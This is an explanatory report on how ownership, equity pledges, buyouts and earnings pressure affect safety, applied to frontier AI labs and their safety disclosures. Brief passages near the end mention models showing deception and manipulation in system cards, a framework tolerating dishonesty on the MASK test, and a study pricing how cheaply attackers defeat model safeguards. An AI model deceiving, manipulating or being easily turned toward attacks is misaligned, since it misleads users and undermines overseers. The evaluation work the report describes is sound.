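### Does giving shares away help?

Anthropic's founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Each holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, so a founder who kept the pledge would be left with about $4 billion. A 15% fall in the share price would cost that founder $0.6 billion instead of $3 billion.

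The charities would bear the rest of the loss, and a founder who cares about their work might mind that just as much. A founder can also give away shares without giving up the votes. Rijo found two contracts among the prospectus exhibits that permanently let Dario Amodei vote Anthropic shares owned by charities.

Anthropic's job advertisements used to promise that the company would add three shares for every one an employee pledged to charity, up to half of the employee's equity. Suppose an employee with 1,000 shares pledged 500. The company would add 1,500, so the charity would receive 2,000. If the price then fell by $10 a share, the employee would lose $5,000 on the shares they kept, and the charity would lose $20,000. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $10,000 and the charity nothing.

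A pledge like this reduces an employee's selfish interest in a high share price but can increase their unselfish interest in it. Someone who expects the charity to save many lives or fund AI safety research could sincerely believe that protecting the share price does more good than delaying a release.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published survey or study compares how much equity lab employees own with their views on safety or their willingness to speak out. The closest evidence comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied American companies that had misreported their finances. Those that gave ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers.

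That finding supports the idea that equity discourages dissent, but fraud differs from AI safety. Exposing fraud almost always lowers the share price, whereas a warning about a dangerous model might prevent an accident that would lower it much further. Lab employees may also care more about the danger, since many believe it threatens their own lives.

Anthropic's lock-up dates offer a chance to test whether the fear of losing money keeps staff quiet. If it does, public criticism should become more common after staff have been able to sell their shares. Resignations alone would be a poor measure, since people who have just become rich may leave because they no longer need to work.

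## What happened to safety after private equity buyouts in other industries?

There are too few frontier labs, and they disclose too little about their testing, for anyone to measure precisely how their owners affect safety. Researchers have much better records of private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money that the company must then repay. The firm's managers are paid in much the same way as venture capital managers, and they typically sell the company after three to seven years. More people died or came to harm after some kinds of buyout, and fewer after others.

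Buyouts are easier to study than most changes of ownership because control passes on a known date, often at hundreds of sites at once. Government agencies record deaths, injuries and failed inspections at those sites, whoever owns them. Researchers can therefore compare a site's safety record before and after a purchase with the records of similar sites that were not bought.

Suppose injuries at a factory fall from 8 to 6 per 100 workers after a buyout. If injuries at similar factories fell from 8 to 7 over the same years, the buyout can explain only half of the drop. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the buyout, so researchers check whether they moved together beforehand. Even if they did, buyers may have picked factories that were about to change anyway.

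### Nursing homes and hospitals

The most worrying results come from American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

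In a difference-in-differences comparison, buyouts raised this death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this with patients' addresses. Most people choose a home nearby, so two similar patients may go to different homes because of where they live. By this method, going to a buyout-owned home raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. That implies roughly 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years, compared with about 3,400 under the simpler estimate.

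Nursing assistants and junior nurses, who do most of the daily work of moving patients and preventing infections, provided about 3% fewer hours of care after a buyout. Hours from registered nurses, the most qualified group, rose by about 10%. The nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled and their rent rose by 77%, partly because new owners often sold the buildings and made the homes rent them back.

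The staffing cuts probably can't explain the larger estimate on their own. Gupta and colleagues use earlier research on nurse staffing and deaths to calculate that cuts of this size would raise the death rate by about 0.25 points. That is close to the simpler estimate but only an eighth of the larger one. Either the homes also became more dangerous in other ways, or the larger estimate is too high.

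Other research on nursing homes is less alarming. Huang and Bowblis also used patients' addresses to study five chains in Ohio and found little evidence of worse care, though they did not examine deaths. Two other teams found that homes owned by buyout firms did as well as or better than other homes during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Hospital patients suffered more accidents and infections after buyouts, but deaths did not rise. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared about 660,000 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. Over the three years after a buyout, problems that patients developed in hospital rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals. Infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, rose by 37.7%, even though the hospitals inserted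 16% fewer lines.

The absolute increase was small, at 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays, or about one in 2,200. Deaths in hospital fell slightly after buyouts, but the hospitals also transferred more patients elsewhere. By 30 days after discharge, the difference in deaths had disappeared.

Results from the rest of health care are mixed, according to the review of earlier work in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found that emergency visits among family doctors' patients fell by 1.4% after buyouts, while avoidable hospital admissions did not change significantly.

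New owners can also pay for equipment that saves lives. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 9.7% at German hospitals after a takeover. The hospitals also became more likely to have a laboratory for treating blocked arteries. Not every takeover is a private equity buyout, so this is weaker evidence about private equity than the American studies.

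### Workplaces and restaurants

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. They studied 395 American sites belonging to 114 such companies, including factories, warehouses and shops. They matched each site with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Before the buyouts, there were about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. In the four years afterwards, the rate fell by 0.7 to 1.0 relative to the matched sites, a drop of 11% to 15%.

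Government inspectors making surprise visits also found serious violations 22% to 29% less often, which suggests that the sites really were safer and that the companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. The improvement doesn't seem to come from closing the most dangerous workplaces either, because the companies cut more jobs at sites that already had few injuries.

Managers told Cohn and colleagues that their new owners collected more data and watched daily operations more closely. One former buyout executive said his firm sometimes expected a company's earnings to fall for two years while it invested in improvements. The study found no clear change in safety at companies that were already private before the buyout, although that sample was much smaller. Leaving the stock market may therefore have helped, if listed companies neglect safety to please impatient shareholders.

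Restaurants also became safer. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) examined health inspections in Florida from 2002 to 2012, when investment firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Critical violations, such as storing food at the wrong temperature, fell by about 15% after the buyouts. The improvement reached 25% after four years, according to a summary by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

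Restaurants provide an unusually good test of whether the new owners caused the change. Many chains run some restaurants themselves and license their name and menu to independent franchisees, who run the rest. A fund that buys a chain gains much more control over the restaurants the chain runs. Bernstein and Sheen found that critical violations fell mainly in those restaurants, while the drop at franchised ones was too small to distinguish from chance. If the funds had only picked chains that were about to improve, both kinds of restaurant should have improved about equally.

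### When pollution becomes expensive

These studies cover different industries, so they cannot easily show why safety improved in some and worsened in others. *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) compares places within a single industry, using records of the chemicals that companies pumped into 166,279 American oil and gas wells to crack the rock (fracking). Some of these chemicals are toxic and can contaminate groundwater.

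In states that enforced environmental rules more strictly than average, buyout-owned companies reduced their relative use of toxic chemicals by about 25%. They used more where the threat of regulation receded. In 2015 the federal government planned new fracking rules for federal and Native American land, but a court blocked them and the Trump administration later withdrew them. From 2016 to 2018, when companies had little reason to expect new rules there, buyout-owned companies' use of toxic chemicals on that land rose by about 40% relative to their use elsewhere.

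Bellon argues that buyouts give managers stronger reasons to maximise profit, which makes a company more careful when it would have to pay a lot for causing harm and less careful when it would pay little. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent a 1% chance of $5 billion of harm. It would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so an owner liable for all the damage should buy it. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, it would save the owner just $5 million on average, and an owner who cared only about profit would not buy it.

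A manager on a fixed salary might neglect the precaution in the first case out of laziness, or pay for it in the second out of conscience. Someone with a large share of the profit has a stronger reason to choose the more profitable option in both cases.

Liability can also matter for financiers who own no shares. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon examined a 1996 American law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up their borrowers' pollution. The affected borrowers polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%.

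### Why did the results differ?

The table compares the conditions in each setting.

| Setting | Safety after buyouts | Can the people at risk judge it? | What does harm cost the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Worse | Rarely | Often little, because government pays a set daily rate |
| Hospitals | More accidents and infections, no more deaths | Rarely | Medicare reduces payments for poor results |
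| Workplaces of formerly listed companies | Better | Often | Fines, injury claims and lost working time |
| Restaurants | Better | Partly | Fines, closure and lost customers |
| Oil and gas wells under strict rules | Better | Rarely | Possible penalties and clean-up costs |
| Oil and gas wells under weak rules | Worse | Rarely | Often little |

Nursing home patients are often frail and tend to go to the nearest home. Earlier studies found that poor official ratings deter few or none of them. A restaurant can lose customers much faster if it makes them ill. Government programmes provide about 75% of an average nursing home's revenue and do not pay more for better care. Gupta and colleagues found that official quality ratings fell after buyouts only at homes that relied heavily on Medicare.

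Heavy debt probably makes safety worse, since money that goes to lenders cannot pay for nurses or repairs. Staffing and ratings fell more at nursing homes that already had large debts before the buyout, and workplace injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt. In one of the largest nursing home deals, the investment firm Carlyle bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the chain's buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. ManorCare eventually could not pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018. But buyouts of restaurants and factories also involve a lot of debt, so debt alone cannot explain why nursing homes did worse.

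Inspections don't fully explain the difference either. Officials inspect and rate both restaurants and nursing homes, and Medicare penalises hospitals for the accidents and infections that increased after buyouts. The penalties may have been too small to matter, or the hospitals may not have known how to prevent the problems with fewer staff.

Private equity owners seem to protect what inspectors care about most. In restaurants, critical violations fell after buyouts but minor ones did not. Nursing homes added registered nurses, whose hours regulators check closely, and cut the hours of less qualified staff. A more innocent explanation for both patterns is that the owners concentrated on what mattered most for customers and patients.

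With only a few industries to compare, nobody can say exactly how much each condition matters. Bellon's study gives the best reason to emphasise liability, because it compares companies doing the same work under different rules.

### How much does this say about AI labs?

The size of these effects is weak evidence of how much venture capital affects safety, because a buyout gives the investors full control. A fund that buys a nursing home chain can replace its managers, change their pay and sell its buildings. Venture investors hold small stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and cannot do any of this.

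Two of the studies suggest that control matters a lot. Restaurants improved mainly where the new owner was in charge. Bellon also examined deals in which a private equity fund pays for a group of wells in return for part of the income, but the drilling company makes the decisions. These deals did not reduce pollution, even in states with strict enforcement. The comparison with venture capital is imperfect. The fund in these deals earns money only from particular wells, while a venture fund gains from anything that raises a lab's value and so has more reason to care how the whole company behaves.

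Investors might still affect companies they don't control by changing those companies' competitors. Bernstein and Sheen found that franchised restaurants near chain-run ones gradually improved too, which they attribute to competition. In AI, competition could similarly lead labs to rush when a rival does.

Labs also have much less debt than most companies after a buyout. According to Gupta and colleagues, a typical buyout uses about five dollars of debt for each dollar of the investors' own money. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic as rent. If Anthropic used them all, that debt would be less than 3% of Anthropic's value when it listed. But Anthropic's fixed payments for computing could squeeze its other spending in a bad year, much as ManorCare's rent did.

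Buyout and venture funds also make money in different ways. Many buyouts depend on running an established business more cheaply, so the obvious risk is that the owner will cut staff or maintenance. Venture investors are betting on enormous growth, so they have less reason to object to the cost of a safety team than to the months its work might add to a release.

The comparison is strongest on who suffers the harm and whether anyone can foresee it. A business can switch to a rival if a lab's model makes obvious mistakes, as a diner can choose another restaurant. But the business would struggle to judge whether the model might help a criminal attack a hospital's computers. The hospital's patients never chose the model, so they are more like people living near a polluting well than like diners.

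If Bellon is right, how investors' desire for profit affects safety depends partly on which harms the law makes labs pay for. A lab that expected to pay for most of the harm its models caused might become safer under owners who cared more about profit. But no company can pay out more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people, however strict the law was. Liability therefore does the least to encourage caution about the worst disasters, the ones that most concern the labs' critics.

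These studies also measure harms that are common enough to count. Researchers could detect a change in workplace injuries because the average site had dozens over a few years. A company can reduce everyday injuries while neglecting something that might cause a rare disaster, and injury counts could miss that danger. Cohn and colleagues describe an example from BP, which was a listed company and not a buyout. Managers at its refinery in Texas, under pressure to cut costs, twice removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005.

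If labs respond to pressure from owners as nursing homes and restaurants seem to have, they will protect the safety work that regulators and customers check. The work most at risk would be the kind that outsiders rarely see, such as the internal monitoring that OpenAI extended only after the Hugging Face break-in.

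## Do impatient shareholders make firms less safe?

Shareholders who want quick results may weaken safety even when none of them owns enough of a company to control it. American companies whose profits only just meet the stock market's expectations have roughly 12% more workplace injuries than other companies. No single outside investor controls most of these companies, so they resemble frontier labs more than companies after a buyout do. But companies tend to have fewer injuries and product recalls when their shareholders keep large stakes for years and monitor how managers run the business.

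### How researchers measure patience

Researchers cannot see how long investors expect to hold their shares, so they estimate the investor horizon from past trading. A fund that owns $10 billion of shares and replaces $8 billion of them each year holds a share for about 15 months on average, while a fund of the same size that replaces $1 billion a year holds one for about ten years.

The accounting scholar Brian Bushee also considers the size of investors' stakes. *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors* (2017) describes his scheme, in which "transient" institutions trade often and own small stakes, while "dedicated" institutions own large stakes and keep them. Institutions in a third class rarely trade but spread their money across many companies. Bushee calls them "quasi-indexers" in *Institutional Investor Classification Data*.

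Both methods would probably classify a venture fund as patient, because it holds large stakes in a few companies and seldom sells. But a fund in the ninth year of a ten-year life may badly need to sell, and its trading record would not show this until it sold. Research on investor horizon is therefore more informative about Anthropic's shareholders since its listing than about the venture funds that backed it earlier.

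### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Stock market analysts forecast companies' quarterly profit per share, and missing a forecast can be costly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after its profit per share for one quarter of 2004 was a cent below the forecast.

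Caskey and Ozel matched government injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 companies. They suspected that companies that met an earnings forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, had often strained to do so. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median workplace at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. After accounting for other differences between the companies, the gap was 5% to 15%.

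The pressure to cut safety spending is greatest when a company is close to its earnings target. Suppose analysts expect a company with 500 million shares to earn $1 a share this quarter, and it is heading for 98 cents. It could make up the missing $10 million by cancelling safety training. If that leads to injuries that cost the company $15 million over the next three years, shareholders lose overall, but the company meets its forecast. A company heading for 80 cents would be $100 million short and would miss the forecast even if it cancelled the training, while one heading for $1.20 would have no reason to cancel it.

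The data fit this explanation fairly well. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. They were also more common where each employee produced more, perhaps because people were working faster or longer. This second link was weak, with 10% more output per employee going with only about 1% more injuries. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so the evidence on spending is indirect.

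Companies that narrowly missed their forecasts had probably also strained to meet them, but Caskey and Ozel counted them in the comparison group. If those companies neglected safety too, the true effect of the pressure is larger than the measured one. The true effect could also be smaller if companies that land just above a forecast differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker at companies with strong unions, expensive injury insurance or a reliance on government contracts. Injuries had immediate consequences for these companies, because unions enforce safety rules and governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

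Pressure to meet a forecast may also harm people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to their forecasts. Another study found that Chinese state-owned companies under pressure to meet profit targets emitted more toxic gas, so targets can lead to this kind of neglect under state owners as well as private investors.

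### Which shareholders help and which do harm?

Analysts publish the forecasts that put companies under pressure, but they may also make companies safer by watching them. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially when the analysts worked nearby. These companies were also more likely to link the chief executive's pay to safety. This is compatible with forecast pressure making companies less safe, because analysts could improve safety over most of the year and still make it worse in a quarter when the company is about to miss a forecast.

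Attention from senior managers seems to work in a similar way. In a study that UCLA Anderson Review summarises, workplaces that were easy to reach from head office normally had fewer violations, but they had more when the company was under pressure to meet a forecast.

Some investors appear to make workplaces less safe without controlling the company. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. *Short-Selling Pressure and Workplace Safety* (2022) used a natural experiment to show that pressure from short sellers increased injuries, by about 10% according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Institutional investor activism and employee safety* found more injuries and illness at companies where activist institutions had pressed for changes. Activists usually own only a minority stake, so even small shareholders may affect safety.

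Patient investors tend to make firms safer. *Institutional ownership stability and product quality failures* found that companies with more stable institutional owners had fewer and less serious product recalls from 2012 to 2021. The link was stronger for stable owners who actively choose their shares than for passive ones such as index funds. These owners also seemed to reduce the use of stock options in executives' pay, which can reward managers for taking risks.

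Patience therefore seems to help most when the investor is also paying attention. *Institutional shareholder distraction and workplace safety* tested the effect of attention by studying periods when extreme share price movements in unrelated industries distracted a company's shareholders. A typical increase in distraction (one standard deviation) went with about 11% more injuries. This is fairly good evidence that shareholders influence safety, because events in an unrelated industry should have little direct effect on a company's workplace safety.

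Two other studies support the idea that long-term owners improve safety. *Institutional investors and workplace safety* (Chung, Choi and Pham, 2025) found lower injury rates at companies with more institutional owners, especially dedicated ones located near the company's workplaces. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that greater board independence improved safety mainly at companies with many long-term, employee-friendly institutional shareholders. This could be a good sign for Anthropic's trust, whose directors are independent, but they may still need shareholders who tolerate caution.

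Impatient investors can also be useful. Giannetti's *Adapting to Radical Change* found that companies with more short-term investors coped better when competition in their industry suddenly changed, partly because they introduced new products. But critics fear that frontier labs will introduce products too quickly.

### Listed and private companies

If the stock market makes companies neglect outsiders, private companies should do less harm. Shive and Forster (2019) tested this in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, using American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without private equity backing emitted about 33% less than listed companies of similar size in the same industry and state, while those with private equity backing were no different from listed companies.

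This suggests that the type of private owner matters more than staying off the stock market, but the comparison has weaknesses. Many of the independent energy companies were cooperatives, which belong to their customers and have little in common with a venture-backed lab. Only about 2% of the companies in the emissions data had private equity backing, too few to rule out a difference. The result also depends on statistical adjustments, without which independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones.

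Among the listed companies, those whose share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits had higher emissions, which fits the idea that short-term pressure does harm. Companies with more of their shares owned by mutual funds had lower emissions.

Theory also gives a reason to expect listed companies to pollute less. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* points out that a shareholder with a tiny stake loses almost nothing when the company spends money on cleaner production, but breathes the same air as everyone else. Small shareholders should therefore vote for cleaner production, just as the pension fund in the earlier worked example preferred to delay a release. They may have few chances to vote this way at a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the votes.

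Researchers have hardly studied whether venture-backed companies make safer or more dangerous products. The closest evidence comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which examined 950 AI medical devices that American regulators had cleared for sale. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for testing, medical specialty and year of clearance, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6.

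Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. Longer testing might have revealed some of those faults before launch.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors in listed companies may push for faster launches, but they did not test this. Listed companies may instead have more recalls because they sell their devices to many more hospitals, which gives faults more chances to appear. If investor pressure does explain the gap, the result weakens the case against venture capital, because private device companies had fewer recalls and venture funds back many of them.

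### Safety when money is short

A company may also neglect safety because it can't afford it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits the year before. Accidents can themselves reduce profits, and using earlier profits reduced the risk of confusing that effect with the effect of profits on safety. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower, which would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

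The link between profitability and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. That counts against the explanation that good managers make airlines both safe and profitable. The link was strongest among small airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Large airlines may have found it easier to borrow, or regulators may have watched them more closely.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) similarly found that workplace injuries rose when companies had more debt or an unexpected shortage of cash, and fell after an unexpected gain. They also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, which gives patient shareholders a financial reason to prevent injuries.

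Studies of lenders disagree. Many loans require the borrower to keep a financial measure, such as net worth, above a threshold. If the measure falls below the threshold, the lender can demand early repayment or new terms. Researchers can compare companies just below the threshold with companies just above it, which should be similar in most other ways.

*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) used this method and found that in the year after a breach, accidents rose by 22% and safety penalties by 83%. Accidents rose only at companies with heavy debts or no credit rating. *From debt breaches to employee safety* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same method but found that injuries fell substantially, especially when the bank had a good record on employee relations.

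The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Chatterjee and colleagues counted cases brought by government safety inspectors, while Hu and colleagues looked at injuries. Inspectors might open more cases at a company in financial trouble because worried staff complain more often. Neither study settles whether lenders usually make companies safer.

Having plenty of money doesn't guarantee safety either. Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says* describes a study of American mines in which a 1% rise in a mineral's price increased serious injuries and deaths by 0.15%. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the price would increase serious injuries and deaths by about 11%. When prices are high, a mine loses more money by stopping work for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are growing very fast, so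 they may have more in common with a mine in a boom than with a struggling airline.

### What this predicts for a lab

These studies suggest that a lab is most likely to neglect safety when it is slightly short of a target and can still reach it. For a listed lab, that would usually be in the last weeks of a quarter. Managers could hurry a release, move staff from testing to a product launch, or give customers computing power meant for safety work.

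Anthropic will soon publish its first annual results as a listed company. Its listing price and valuation imply about 18 billion shares, so the margin of two cents a share in Caskey and Ozel's study would be about $360 million. Anthropic earned roughly that much revenue every two days in the third quarter. Releasing a model or paying for testing slightly earlier or later could therefore determine whether it meets a profit forecast, although investors in such a fast-growing company may care more about revenue.

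A private lab has no published profit forecasts, so the nearest equivalent is the growth it hopes to show before a funding round. The airline evidence suggests that this target would put the most pressure on a small lab with little cash, but the timing of the labs' known decisions neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Studies by Caskey and Ozel and by Chatterjee and colleagues found that unions weakened the effect of financial pressure on safety, because the people in danger were employees who could bargain with the company. Lab employees can bargain too, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't work at the lab.

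### Why rare disasters may be different

Even fatal airline accidents were too rare for Rose to study with much precision. The average airline had 0.165 a year, so Rose mainly counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together, assuming they had the same underlying causes. That assumption is reasonable for aircraft, since the same mistake can cause either a damaged wing or a crash. It may be wrong for AI, because the faults that annoy customers every day could have little to do with the causes of a catastrophe.

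Researchers could not learn whether financial pressure makes catastrophes more likely just by counting them. Suppose a company normally has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and financial pressure raises that chance by 12%, to 1.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 115,000 years of company records with the pressure and another 115,000 without it.

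Patient shareholders may also do little to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that would destroy a $1 trillion lab. It saves shareholders $1 billion a year on average, so it is not worth the money to them whether they hold their shares for one year or ten. If the accident would also do $5 trillion of harm to everyone else, the precaution is worth $6 billion a year to society. A longer horizon makes shareholders care more about the company's future losses, but most of the harm from this accident would fall on people outside the company.

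*Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives a real example of such a gap. Drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively could cause addiction and deaths that cost society far more than the companies had to pay.

Minor incidents could give some warning of a lab's larger risks, but they are easy to misread. Among the biggest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, and Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of theirs. A lab that publishes many near misses could likewise be more dangerous than its rivals or more honest about its incidents.

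## Do labs without venture investors behave differently?

If venture investors make labs careless, labs without such investors should be more careful. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs get their money from their parent companies, and DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. As a group, these labs have not been visibly more careful than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Labs without venture investors still have owners who want a return. Google and Meta are listed companies, though their founders control most of the votes, and both took venture money early on. Comparing them with venture-backed labs therefore tests only whether having venture investors now makes a difference.

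### Two late safety reports

Labs usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes how they built and tested it. In 2024 Google, xAI and other companies promised at an international summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. One governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. If they did so before the release, Google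 published the results late, which is less serious than skipping the tests.

xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it released on July 9, 2025. The model still had no system card eight days later, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the gap. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the launch. Microsoft, which sold access to the model through its cloud, ran its own tests. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page warns customers that the model was "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way and more likely to produce harmful content.

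OpenAI and Meta also fell short that year. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, as Fortune (2025) noted, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. Four labs with very different owners disclosed too little or too late within about six months. Google has no venture investors, so they can't have caused its delay.

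### How the labs compare in 2026

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. The table shows their overall scores, out of 4.3, and each lab's funding. The testing column covers the main model the index examined at each lab.

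| Lab | Main funding | Safety framework | Outside testing before release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture, strategic, state and other funds | Yes, but dropped its promise to pause alone | UK government institute | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Mostly strategic, some venture | Yes, but can adjust to rivals' behaviour | At least five groups | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | Yes, broader but without its earlier pause commitments | At least three groups | 2.01 |
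| Meta | Listed parent | Yes, fuller but weaker on pausing | Several groups | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | Venture, strategic and state, then a listing in 2026 | None | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent | None | None reported | 0.87 |
| xAI | Founder, venture, state and other funds, then SpaceX | Yes, replaced in December 2025 | None reported | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | None | None reported | 0.47 |
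| Mistral | Venture, then strategic | None | None reported | 0.33 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Mostly venture | None known | None known | Not rated |

The five rated labs that have raised venture money average 1.36, and the other four average 1.17. That small difference would reverse if the index left out Anthropic. The five American-owned labs average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, a gap about six times as large. Nine labs are too few to separate the effect of funding from the effects of nationality, size and leadership. DeepSeek, for example, is the only one that grew out of a hedge fund, and it is also Chinese.

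There is even less evidence that promises to pause development depend on funding. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. Google and Meta did so without having to attract venture investors. Some of the companies tied their commitments to what competitors do, which suggests that rivalry contributed to the change.

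Labs have also changed their conduct while their funding stayed the same. A year after its thin report on Llama 4, Meta published a detailed one on its Muse Spark model and hired outside specialists to test for deception and hacking skills. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index.

xAI moved the other way, from fourth to seventh, although it was publishing more than before. It had released a risk management framework with the Grok 4 card in August 2025. xAI (2025) presented this as a set of measurable limits, but *AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful** objected that the only limit on misalignment was too lax. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in just under half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The critique argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment anyway.

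xAI replaced the framework on December 31, 2025, the day before a California law began to require large developers to publish one. The new version also appeared days before xAI announced its January funding round, but the legal deadline explains the date better. The next update, from xAI (2026), came in June and no longer listed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the standards it draws on. The index's reviewers complained that nothing in xAI's procedures links a breached threshold to a decision about release.

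xAI did publish cards for later models, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The first recorded more deception and manipulation than Grok 4 had shown. Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, describes as improvements to safety, too late for the index to count them. Elon Musk controlled xAI throughout, so its record may reflect Musk's priorities more than those of its investors.

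Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are funded differently, but their frameworks have come to share many features. Dubach notes that regulation may explain the similarity. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have followed Anthropic's example, or all three labs may have been preparing for the same rules.

### What do the ratings measure?

A lab can raise its grade from the Future of Life Institute by publishing more, even if it does no extra safety work. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice and must assume that companies report truthfully. One of the six areas it grades is information sharing, where one measure is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one.

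The index is partly meant to reward disclosure, because the Future of Life Institute wants to put pressure on companies' reputations. But rewarding disclosure makes the grades a weak guide to whether a model is safe. The index found no lab that had asked independent experts to check the quality of its safety evaluations, so even the best grades depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

Tests of the models avoid some of this problem. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could defeat those on Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

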